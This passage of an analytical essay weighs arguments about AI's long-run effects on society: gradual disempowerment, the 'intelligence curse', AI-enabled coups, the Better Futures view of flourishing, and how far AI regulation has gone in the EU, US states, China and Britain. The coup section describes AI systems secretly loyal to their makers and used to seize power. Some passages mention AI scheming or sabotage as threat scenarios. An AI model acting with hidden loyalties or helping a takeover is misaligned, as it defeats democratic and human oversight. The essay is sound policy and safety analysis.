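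An obvious remedy is to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then depend for their income on a state that no longer depended on them for taxes, and would have to rely on it to keep treating them well. The objection is fair, but the problem is much smaller if citizens can still vote out a government that pays them badly.

The fourth step seems the weakest, because people who aren't needed can still have power. A shareholder who has never worked for a company can still collect dividends and vote against its directors, and people might keep control of an automated economy in the same way. For the argument to work, ownership and voting rights would also have to stop giving people control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest this might happen because AI systems may act too quickly for people to oversee and may draft laws too complicated for people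 to use. But these problems would come later than job losses, and people would have time to use the power they still had.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a similar reply, suggesting that society can deal with these problems as they appear, whereas an AI takeover or a coup may not be noticed until it is too late. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. Humans, it argues, are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so an aligned AI might do better, and refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. Its guess is that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power.

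The point about timing is strong against the harsher version, since people would surely notice if they couldn't afford food. It is weaker against the milder version, in which incomes keep rising and voters have little to complain about until they have lost most of their influence. The point about aligned AI depends on whom the AI is aligned with, because a system that faithfully serves a company's owners won't necessarily serve the workers they have just dismissed.

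### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago's *The Intelligence Curse*, which he and Rudolf Laine developed into a 2025 essay series of the same name, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI to oil. Rentier states get most of their revenue from a natural resource rather than from taxing what their citizens produce. A government that depends on oil revenue needs some people to pump and ship the oil, but it gains little by educating everyone else. Drago and Laine think that governments and companies that depend on AI for revenue will have even less reason to invest in people, since AI could also do the work that oil states still need people for.

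AI could weaken a government's financial incentive to educate children. In a hypothetical case, a government spends $50,000 on a child's schooling, which adds $300,000 to the child's lifetime earnings. At a tax rate of 30%, the treasury gets back $90,000. If AI reduces the extra earnings to $30,000, the treasury gets back only $9,000 and loses $41,000 per child.

The series predicts that the change will begin with a freeze on entry-level hiring, followed by layoffs at increasingly senior levels. Drago gives a more than 90% chance that AI will outperform people at most economically valuable work within 1 to 20 years. He expects the change to become permanent one to five years after such systems become widely available, which would leave time for perhaps one election.

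The argument depends on two premises: that governments look after people mainly because they are economically productive, and that people who are no longer productive can't force governments to look after them. The first premise is weaker. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensions, partly because retired people vote, even though retired people produce little that a government can tax.

The comparison with oil is also shaky. The resource curse is the idea that countries rich in natural resources tend to do worse in the long run than countries without them, which the economist Paul Krugman calls a "familiar though controversial proposition". Even if it is true, it is mostly about how economies develop, while Drago and Laine's argument depends on how governments treat people they don't need.

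On that question, oil states have a mixed record. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each country had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s, when both were desperately poor. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the money. Norway did better than either, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen.

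Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. The economists Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. This evidence is probably the best reply to the intelligence curse argument. If the outcome depends on a country's institutions when the money arrives, the richest democracies, where much of the AI industry is based, start from a better position than most oil states did.

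This is only a partial reply because many countries don't have such institutions, and those that do may not keep them. Oman's case is also less reassuring than it looks. Eibl and Hertog think autocrats in oil states tend to build welfare systems when they face a credible threat of revolt, and a ruler with automated police would have less reason to fear one.

### AI-enabled coups

Good institutions also offer less protection if a few people can overthrow them. In the paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could make this possible even in established democracies. In an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson distinguishes military coups, in which part of the armed forces seizes power, from executive coups, in which a leader already in office removes the limits on their power.

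Both kinds currently need help from many people. Suppose a plan requires the cooperation of 1,000 soldiers and officials, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing or blocking it. The chance that nobody does is about 0.004%. If AI systems can do most of the work and the plan needs only ten people, that chance is about 90%. Real conspirators don't decide independently, since people tend to join a coup that looks likely to win, but the number of people a plotter has to trust clearly matters.

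The paper describes several ways AI could reduce that number. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. The leaders of an AI company could sell the army systems that are secretly loyal to them. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons.

The last of these is the easiest to doubt, because it requires one group to stay well ahead of everyone else. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, written after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, predicts that rival companies and eventually open models will catch up, as they usually have. If so, nobody will have exclusive access for long. But wider access makes another route to a coup easier, because, as the same post warns, smaller groups with less expertise will be able to attack important digital systems.

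Anyone who hacked a government would also have to govern, which means collecting taxes, policing the streets and getting courts to cooperate. Today that still takes thousands of people who can refuse. The danger would grow as governments automated these jobs, but that would take years and happen mostly in public, so legislatures would have a chance to insist that no single person control a military system. A secret loyalty built into a system would be harder to deal with, because inspectors might be unable to detect it.

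Some remedies for one of these problems could make another worse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to share their most capable systems with several institutions, so that no small group has sole access. But if companies shared them very widely, every firm and government could replace its staff sooner, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

### Whether it is already too late

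By 2026 some people in AI safety were asking whether their field had already failed. *Have we already lost?*, a series from April of that year, begins with the plan as its author understood it in 2024. He had helped write the original proposal for responsible scaling policies. Companies would promise to pause when their models became dangerous, giving researchers time to get useful work out of AI systems that were capable but not yet too dangerous. The researchers would then turn that work into technical and political solutions. He thinks people put the least effort into this last step, and that many hoped to improvise.

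He has become more pessimistic for several reasons. The companies' promises look unlikely to hold. AI has improved so quickly that he can't rule out nearly complete automation of coding by 2028. Ambitious research projects, including attempts to work out exactly what happens inside a model, haven't had major success. Most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, now works at Anthropic, so the whole field could suffer if Anthropic is wrong about something important. And the Trump administration has opposed "AI safety" by name and antagonised allies whose help an international agreement would need.

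His answer to the question is still no. Almost nobody in AI companies or governments wants to die, and he doubts that any major actor would knowingly release a misaligned superintelligence. The American public is very sceptical of AI, though mostly because of jobs and electricity use. Government testing institutes and company safety teams have survived, and many have grown. Once-abstract dangers now have concrete examples, such as Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws, and people are usually more reasonable about concrete dangers. He also thinks European governments are now more willing to take drastic action against the United States if they believe that AI threatens a catastrophe.

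Two of his reasons are about the technology and the companies building it. Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI despite having less computing power, which matters to people whose plans rely on a cautious company being in the lead. And improvised alignment methods have kept working longer than some people expected. As of April 2026, he had seen no AI system pursue its own goals coherently and no deliberate sabotage inside the companies. This kind of evidence can go out of date quickly, and a reader pointed out that it was weak from the start, because in some of the most alarming scenarios AI systems don't scheme until they are more capable.

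Other readers questioned the politics. One asked what a European leader could do to slow an American company, and suggested that the Netherlands might have the most leverage, since Taiwan's chip factories use Dutch machines. Another doubted that popular anger about AI would help much, because what angry voters want may do nothing about the worst risks or even make good rules harder to pass later. A third objected to counting a problem as lost once the AI safety field can't control it, since others may still be able to.

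This last objection matters most for the trajectory claim. The series is about one community's plan, which could fail even if courts, voters or a frightened government achieved the same goal another way. Most of the reasons for hope don't depend on the 2024 plan, but they suggest only that society could still change course, not that it is already on a good one.

### Whether the incentive argument proves too much

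If competition and lobbying were enough to cause disaster, there should have been many more disasters. Airlines compete hard and employ good lobbyists, but flying has become far safer over the past half-century. Tobacco companies delayed regulation for decades, as Kulveit and colleagues say, but many governments eventually restricted their advertising, banned smoking indoors and taxed cigarettes heavily. Governments also phased out CFCs, even though DuPont had a great deal of money at stake in them.

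The argument about competition, money and weak rules therefore doesn't show that society will fail, because in each of these cases something pushed the other way. Passengers avoid dangerous airlines, so airlines profit from being safe. Smokers had doctors, courts and voters on their side. A more modest version of the argument still holds: these incentives delay correction until many people have been hurt, as they did with tobacco. Such a delay would be worrying with AI if the harm could not be undone.

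*Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* can avoid the objection because they explain why things went well before. Passengers, workers, soldiers and voters could all demand better treatment because somebody needed them. On this view, the good record of the past two centuries is what we would expect, and it will end when people are no longer needed. History then offers almost no direct test of the view. Oil states come closest, and the evidence from them is mixed.

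The argument also depends on when people stop being needed. Until then, the older record still applies, and citizens can use their bargaining power to secure protections for later, such as legal limits on automated police. The critics need to explain why people wouldn't do this in time. Change might come too quickly, or people whose incomes are rising might see no reason to bother.

Jedlička thinks the critics leave too little room for choice. Borrowing an image from a book on the history of warfare, he argues that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He finds it implausible that a society would slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He doesn't expect that opposition to be calm, and thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI might provoke serious social conflict before the technology arrives. He calls such a break a "social singularity",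 after which AI's development could split into different paths, reverse or jump ahead. This possibility makes both a smooth decline and the optimists' smooth rise less likely.

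## The view that avoiding disaster is not enough

If the opposition that Jedlička expects succeeds, society could avoid catastrophe, voters could keep their power, and almost everyone could become rich and healthy. In *Better Futures* (2025), an essay series from the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that such a society could still miss most of the value within its reach.

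### Surviving and flourishing

*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) treats the expected value of the future as roughly the product of two factors, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe, such as extinction, that leaves the future worth almost nothing. Flourishing is how good the future will be on average if humanity survives, as a share of the best feasible future.

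In his illustration, Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, so the expected value is 8% of the best feasible future. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, and so would raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% (0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1). If people could somehow make every surviving future as good as the best feasible one, the expected value would rise to 80%, a gain of 72 percentage points, or 36 times the 2-point gain from removing all risk of catastrophe.

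Nobody has measured either of these inputs. They are judgements that MacAskill says are close to his own views, and changing them changes the result enormously. In the table below, the first three pairs of inputs come from the series. Someone who thinks any rich and free society is close to ideal might choose the last pair.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfecting Flourishing, compared with removing all risk |
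|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 361 times as large |
| 80% | 10% | 36 times as large |
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 times as large |
| 80% | 90% | 0.4 times as large |

So the model shows how much is at stake if Flourishing is low, but not that society will fall short. The argument that Flourishing is low has to come from the other essays.

A large problem may also be one that people can do little about. In a supplement, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell guess that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on Surviving, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two differences roughly cancel out. For example, a company can stockpile protective masks by itself, while rights for digital beings would need new laws and perhaps treaties. They think that if their case for working on Flourishing fails, the reason is probably low tractability. That would make the future harder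 to improve, but it wouldn't make the trajectory claim any more likely.

The two factors are probably linked, and the supplement gives an example of why that matters. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and Flourishing at 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and Flourishing is 10%. Now suppose someone prevents a catastrophe. Most such catastrophes occur in badly run worlds, so the chance that this world is badly run rises from 50% to 95%, and expected Flourishing falls to 1.9%. A late, forceful response like the Covid lockdowns could therefore avert catastrophe and still be evidence that society isn't heading toward a very good future.

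### Mistakes that nobody complains about

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the invention of agriculture have lived in societies that did something terrible, such as keeping slaves or subjugating women. People at the time, sometimes including the victims, often didn't see that it was wrong. Getting richer doesn't reliably fix such mistakes. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, but by 2025 people were slaughtering more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year.

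An abundant society could make new mistakes of this kind:

- It could treat digital beings as mere software, or it could give them the vote and soon find that they outnumber everyone else. The first would be a disaster if their welfare matters, and the second if human values have some special importance.
- It could misunderstand what makes a life go well. If only pleasant experience matters, a civilisation full of striving and friendship wastes resources that could have supported far more bliss. If achievement and knowledge matter too, a civilisation of blissful machines has lost nearly everything.
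- It could have the wrong number of people. On the total view in population ethics, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, a small and very happy population misses most of the possible value. On a critical-level view, which counts only wellbeing above some threshold, a vast population of mildly happy people could be worse than nobody at all.
- It could give distant star systems to whoever arrives first, and a few owners would then control almost all the resources that anyone will ever have. Or it could leave the stars alone, which some environmentalists would prefer and others would consider a colossal waste.

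Moorhouse and MacAskill think society often has no safe option, because whatever it chooses, some reasonable moral theory implies that it has lost most of the value it could have achieved. They don't say which choices are right. People in a society that chose wrongly might be perfectly content, and the mistake, like the value drift that worried Barnett, might never alarm anyone.

### Value as a product

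Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors, in which case one mistake could spoil an otherwise excellent future. Suppose a society scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 out of 1 on six things that matter. Its average score is high, at 0.78, but the product is only 0.02 because of the single low score.

They then imagine five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them is worth about 0.48.

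Much of this pessimism comes from treating the factors as independent, but a society that thinks carefully about animals, for example, will probably also think carefully about digital beings. If all five factors always took the same value, the average future would be worth about 0.17, more than five times as much as if they were independent, and the chance of a future worth at least half the maximum would rise from less than 0.1% to about 13%. The actual correlation is presumably somewhere between these extremes, which still leaves very good futures in the minority.

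It is also unclear whether the factors multiply. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to the things that make a life go well, where severe depression can make someone miserable despite money, friends and good health. Multiplying seems right for depression but less so for, say, a lack of cultural diversity, which might make a happy society somewhat worse without ruining it. Averaging the six scores above would give the same society 78% instead of 2%.

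### Whether the target is narrow on every moral theory

Some people care mainly that everyone is free and gets to live the life they want. On this view, a common-sense utopia has most of the value any future could have. Moorhouse and MacAskill call moral theories like this "easygoing", and call a theory "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best.

Under the most demanding common theories of value, a future's value keeps growing in proportion to the resources people put to good use. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

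An easygoing theory has to put an upper limit on value, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is surprisingly hard to do well. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity can make only a tiny difference to the total. Over such a small range, value still grows almost in proportion to resources, so the theory turns out to be fussy.

If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, much depends on how the theory treats bad things. Suppose it limits the good and the bad separately, and one happy solar system gets halfway to the upper limit. One miserable solar system then gets halfway to the lower limit, so a civilisation spread across billions of galaxies could lose half its value to suffering around a single star.

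The remaining option is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that this theory is easygoing, but it has a strange consequence. If a million galaxies of happiness exactly balance a million galaxies of misery, adding one happy solar system turns a worthless future into a nearly ideal one.

This is a problem for easygoing theories, but fussy theories have strange consequences too. If value grows in proportion to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this can seem fanatical. Anyone who finds it harder to accept than the odd implications of easygoing theories for a balanced universe has good reason to keep an easygoing theory.

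Someone might also be unsure which theory is right. In one of their examples, a person gives equal weight to three theories. One values a common-sense utopia at 0.01% of the best feasible future, and the other two value it at 80%. The average is about 53%, so the common-sense utopia achieves most of the possible value. They reject this averaging because discovering that the universe was larger would make fussy theories matter less. The methods they prefer give fussy theories more influence, though they don't draw strong conclusions from these methods. The narrow target is therefore plausible but far from established, and two people who agree on every fact about AI could reasonably disagree about it.

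### Futures worse than nothing

A product of factors between 0 and 1 cannot be negative, so it cannot represent a future worse than extinction. Such a future is possible, for example if people spread suffering animals across other planets or ran enormous numbers of digital beings in misery.

When asked about this in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse said that the series left such futures out to keep the argument focused, and that he and MacAskill don't consider them very unlikely or unimportant. This is a fair reason to simplify an example, but the omission also affects the two-factor model. The model can include terrible futures because Flourishing is an average, but MacAskill and Trammell simply assume that the average is positive.

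A small chance of a terrible future could make that assumption false. Suppose humanity survives and has a 95% chance of a future worth 10% of the best feasible one, and a 5% chance of a future that contains as much bad as the best contains good. If good and bad count equally, Flourishing is 4.5%. But MacAskill estimates that bad things should count roughly 4 to 10 times as much as good ones. If they count 4 times as much, Flourishing is about −10%, and raising the chance of survival would make the expected future worse. MacAskill expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, and he may well be right. But his argument requires the chance of a terrible future to be quite small, and the series gives no estimate of it.

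### Why people may not converge on the right values

A narrow target may still be easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers wanted to build them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people will aim at a near-best future in the same way. To do so, most people with power would have to reach the right moral view and care enough to act on it. Surprisingly many readers of their drafts thought that even a dictator would do so after enough reflection.

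Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that avoiding disaster is enough. People agree today that health and money are good, but mostly because both help with almost any kind of life. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who values bliss and someone who values achievement will want very different things. Similarly, two people who walk from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

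Past moral progress is not much more reassuring. It often happened because the victims organised, went on strike and persuaded others. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day can't do that, and neither could digital beings designed never to complain.

A superintelligent adviser could correct people's factual and logical mistakes, which cause much of today's moral disagreement. But people would have to want its advice on what to value. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve goals they already have, and most people might use AI the same way.

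Great wealth might help more, because people eventually run out of things to buy for themselves and could then spend the rest on others. The evidence so far is discouraging. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some may intend to give much more later. Still, people may never run out of selfish uses for money if they want a thousand more years of bliss or a bigger monument than a rival's.

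The most general argument applies whether or not there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If there are, they may be so strange that people who learn them won't want to follow them. If there aren't, people who start from different values have little reason to end up agreeing, however long they reflect. The first possibility is a guess, since nobody knows how strange the truth would seem. The second matters mainly if few kinds of future would count as a utopia, because if many would, rough agreement would be enough to reach one.

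### When trade could work

People with different values may not need to agree. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and don't much care about other galaxies, while a small minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the minority gets the rest, both groups get nearly everything they want. Or if one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they could pool their resources and create people who are both blissful and wise.

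Moorhouse and MacAskill think that this sort of moral trade is the most likely way to reach a very good future if the target is narrow. AI could make it easier by finding deals that no human negotiator would notice and by enforcing contracts between people who don't trust each other. But several things could prevent it:

- If only a few people hold power, as they might after an AI-enabled coup, perhaps none of them will have the right values to bargain for.
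- If everyone wants as many galaxies as possible for one very specific purpose, there is little to trade.
- If a majority makes the rules, it might ban something that it doesn't care about but that a minority values more than anything else.
- If people can make threats, someone who doesn't care about animals could extort money from someone who does by threatening to mistreat them.

The last possibility may be the most dangerous. On theories that give suffering much more weight than happiness, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the value of the future.

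Overall, MacAskill puts Flourishing at 5–10%, up from his earlier estimate of below 1%. Thinking about convergence and trade moved him closer to 10%, and a more detailed analysis then lowered the figure slightly. A tenfold change after studying the arguments suggests the estimate could easily change again.

### On track for viatopia

Aiming directly for a particular future is risky if nobody knows which future is best. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill therefore recommends aiming first for viatopia, a halfway stage from which society could still work out which futures are best and steer toward them. People lost in the wilderness can similarly climb to higher ground and look around before choosing a direction.

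MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and try to build it, but earlier generations' designs often look appalling to later ones. Protopians, a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, deal with the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill objects that AI will bring many huge problems at once, and that protopianism doesn't help people choose, for example, between speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down to make it safer.

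His provisional list of what a viatopia might need includes abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. It also includes keeping many possible futures open, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and arranging public debate so that better arguments tend to win.

A society can move closer to a common-sense utopia while losing the ability to choose a better future. Imagine a country that has cured most diseases and pays everyone a generous income. It has also given the first companies to reach the asteroids permanent ownership of them, and trained its AI systems to preserve today's values forever. A second country has half the income and more disease, but its asteroid leases expire after thirty years and its parliament must reconsider the legal status of digital beings every decade. The second country is probably closer to viatopia,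 even though the first is closer to a common-sense utopia.

The trajectory claim already includes the ability to correct mistakes, but viatopia demands more. Courts and elections are good at dealing with mistakes that hurt people who can sue or vote, while a viatopia would also have to find the mistakes that nobody complains about.

The idea is still vague. A protopian would welcome almost everything on MacAskill's list, so it is hard to name a policy that only a viatopian would support. The clearest difference is probably that a viatopian would delay decisions that are hard to reverse, even when making them now would bring large, immediate benefits. Nobody can describe the destination, so it is also difficult to check whether a society is on track for it.

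### Whether present institutions could get there

Arel (2025) argues in *Viatopia and Buy-In* that society can't simply keep its present mix of democracy and capitalism and add a few safeguards, because the system "is not built to 'foom' well". "Foom" is slang for a sudden explosion in AI capability. Powerful AI would speed up some parts of society much more than others, and Arel worries about parts that already do harm. He lists companies that maximise profit, apps that maximise attention, products that hurt third parties, research into dangerous technologies, and people or groups who mainly want power.

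The argument depends on the acceleration being uneven. If AI made regulators, courts and voters ten times more effective at the same time as it did harmful companies, the balance between them might hardly change. There is some reason to expect companies to move first, since a company can adopt a new system in a week and a legislature may take years to change a law. But Arel lists plausible dangers without measurements, so it is hard to say how large the gap would be.

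He also concedes that the present system might cope if AI advisers helped policymakers, and he thinks most or all of it could remain as a "sturdy base". He is fairly optimistic about ordinary people too. He says most of them are content once they have what they need, and that their everyday choices have together broadly improved knowledge, moral concern and living standards. His main complaint is that nobody has prepared this system for very rapid change.

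A defender of markets might say that we already understand well how to prepare. Governments could make sure several superintelligent systems compete, tax companies for the harm they do to others, and redistribute income. Nobody would have to define the best future, because it would emerge from people's choices.

Welfare economics supports part of this. Under ideal conditions, competitive markets reach an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. But a world in which one person owns almost everything and billions are poor can also meet that condition. To reach a fair outcome, governments may have to redistribute on a huge scale. The need for redistribution doesn't defeat the proposal, because governments already know how to do it and their revenue tends to grow with the economy.

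The harder problem is that markets respond only to those who can pay. Suppose that for $5 a company could raise a digital worker's welfare from 1 to 10. If the law treats the worker as property, the worker has no money to offer, and the company has no reason to spend the $5. A tax on mistreatment would solve this, but only once legislators decided that digital beings can be mistreated. The Forethought essay on convergence makes the more general point that people pursuing their own interests can create low-value lives, such as those of digital servants. Markets with good taxes might well produce a common-sense utopia, and moral trade would need something like them, but people would still have to decide whose welfare counts.

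### If dozens of things have to go right

The more fragile the future is, the more there is to gain from improving it. But Shulman points out in *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies* that great fragility also makes any single improvement less useful, because many other factors will still go wrong.

Suppose the future's value is the product of three independent factors, each ranging from 0 to 1 and averaging 0.5. Its expected value is 12.5% of the maximum, and perfecting one factor raises that to 25%. With fifty such factors, the expected value is about one quadrillionth of the maximum, and doubling it by perfecting one factor still leaves practically nothing. Someone unsure whether there are three factors or fifty should therefore act almost entirely as if there were three.

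One reply is that a single change could improve many factors at once. A society that got better at moral reasoning would probably make better decisions about animals, digital beings and space. If this raised each of five factors from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected value would rise from about 3% to 8%. This is probably the best argument for viatopia, which aims to improve how society makes decisions in general. With fifty factors, though, the same change would leave the expected value below one part in a hundred billion. General improvements are most valuable if the future depends on a handful of linked decisions. If it depends on only one or two, working on those directly would be better.

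## Has government attention produced binding rules?

In November 2023 Barnett made the optimists' central prediction, that governments would regulate AI and tighten the rules as evidence of danger built up. Since then governments have passed several laws on frontier AI and seen some alarming evidence.

### From attention to changed conduct

Public alarm often fades before it achieves much. In a 1972 essay on environmental problems, the economist Anthony Downs called this pattern the issue-attention cycle. At first only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that they can solve the problem quickly. Once they learn what a solution would cost, and who would have to give something up, they gradually lose interest and turn to a newer problem. But the agencies and laws that governments created during the enthusiastic stage usually survive,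 and some keep working for decades.

Downs thought this was most likely to happen with problems that hurt only a minority, arise from something that benefits a majority or a powerful group, and eventually bore people. The risk of an AI catastrophe fits the first two conditions well, since hardly anyone has suffered from it yet and many people find AI useful or make money from it. It fits the third poorly, because AI keeps producing news.

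A government that pays attention to AI can go on to take four more steps:

1. It can sign a declaration or collect pledges, which nobody can enforce.
2. It can pass a law that gives companies duties and lets an authority punish those that ignore them.
3. It can enforce those duties by checking what particular companies do and acting against any that break the law.
4. It can change what companies do, so that they test more or release later than they otherwise would have.

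Only the fourth step makes anyone safer, and a law can easily fail to reach it. Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly sales would lose $500 million by delaying a model to finish a legally required test. If the largest possible fine is $1 million, the company saves money by breaking the law, even if it is certain to be caught. If the largest fine is 3% of sales, or $600 million, obeying is cheaper only when the chance of paying the full fine is above 83%.

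The two fines are roughly the maximum per violation in California and the maximum in the European Union. Real companies also worry about lawsuits, their reputation and orders to withdraw a product, so a smaller chance of punishment may be enough to deter them. The size of the fine and the likelihood of enforcement still matter a great deal.

### Four summits

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul six months later, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they couldn't keep within limits. Neither agreement was binding, since no authority could punish a country or company for breaking it.

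Governments then lost interest. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he wasn't there to talk about AI safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. In February 2026, the Indian hosts of the New Delhi summit emphasised development and wider access to AI, and that summit also ended with a voluntary declaration.

Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* suggests several reasons for the decline in government interest, including new governments, other priorities and a stronger sense of competition. She advises people who work on AI safety to prepare proposals for when an incident revives concern. Events in the summer of 2026 showed that this was good advice.

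The summits fit Downs's cycle well, but legislatures kept legislating as ministers' interest faded. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and California passed its AI law seven months after the Paris summit. The American institute that tests advanced models also survived, although the Trump administration has renamed it twice, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

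### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2025. Companies that offer these models must document how the models work and publish a summary of their training data. Companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. For the first year, however, the European Commission could not fine companies that ignored these duties.

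The Commission gained that power on 2 August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

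A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers to a request for information risks a fine. If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can do its own evaluation of the model, and the Commission can eventually order the company to take it off the market. The Act has therefore moved past the second step, but a request for information is only the start of the third.

Three civil society groups identify a weakness in this process in an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves, including how much computing power they used and how their models performed in tests. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check these reports. Without it, the AI Office could punish a company that admits to a problem more easily than one that hides it.

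While the Commission was starting to enforce one part of the Act, the EU postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Most of these rules were due to start in August 2026, but a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Commission is still collecting comments on the form that some users of high-risk systems will have to fill in.

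This delay is evidence that rules are not tightening steadily, but it is only weak evidence against Barnett's prediction. A biased hiring tool can do serious harm without threatening a catastrophe, and the EU kept the duties that address catastrophic risk.

### American states

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, so the binding US rules come from the states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, all of which focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

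California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law mostly requires companies to say what they will do and then do it. It doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk or let officials block a release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will also matter to the rest of the country and abroad.

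New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the heavier duties apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Developers will have to report a critical incident within 72 hours, or 24 hours in some cases. The largest will also have to register with the state and regularly send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

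Illinois's SB 315 goes further in requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028 to check whether they follow their own frameworks. Tam's *United States* also describes a narrower Connecticut law that protects whistleblowers and requires companies to have internal channels for reporting risks.

The state laws became stricter over time, moving from publication in California to faster reporting in New York and audits in Illinois, roughly as Barnett expected. California may pass another law, because on 18 November it published recommendations for further legislation. According to Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, the recommendations include safety standards, continuing oversight and ways for the state to respond in an emergency. But these are still only recommendations, and the audits in Illinois are more than a year away.

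### China and Britain

China began enforcing rules on generative AI long before Europe did. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot that can influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which enforces these rules, reported in June 2025 that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of one campaign.

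China's rules have clearly changed how companies behave. DeepSeek's chatbot, for instance, avoids questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. China has therefore reached the fourth step, but mostly on matters that have little to do with catastrophe. Its record is good evidence that a determined government can control what AI companies release, but much weaker evidence that governments will use this power against the dangers that worry Barnett's critics.

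Britain started the summits and still has no law on frontier AI. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, but it never introduced the bill after taking office. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), ministers have struggled to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

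The British AI Security Institute has tested many models, but it needs other people's permission to do so. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testers outside the United States from using new frontier models, and that the institute only recently regained access.

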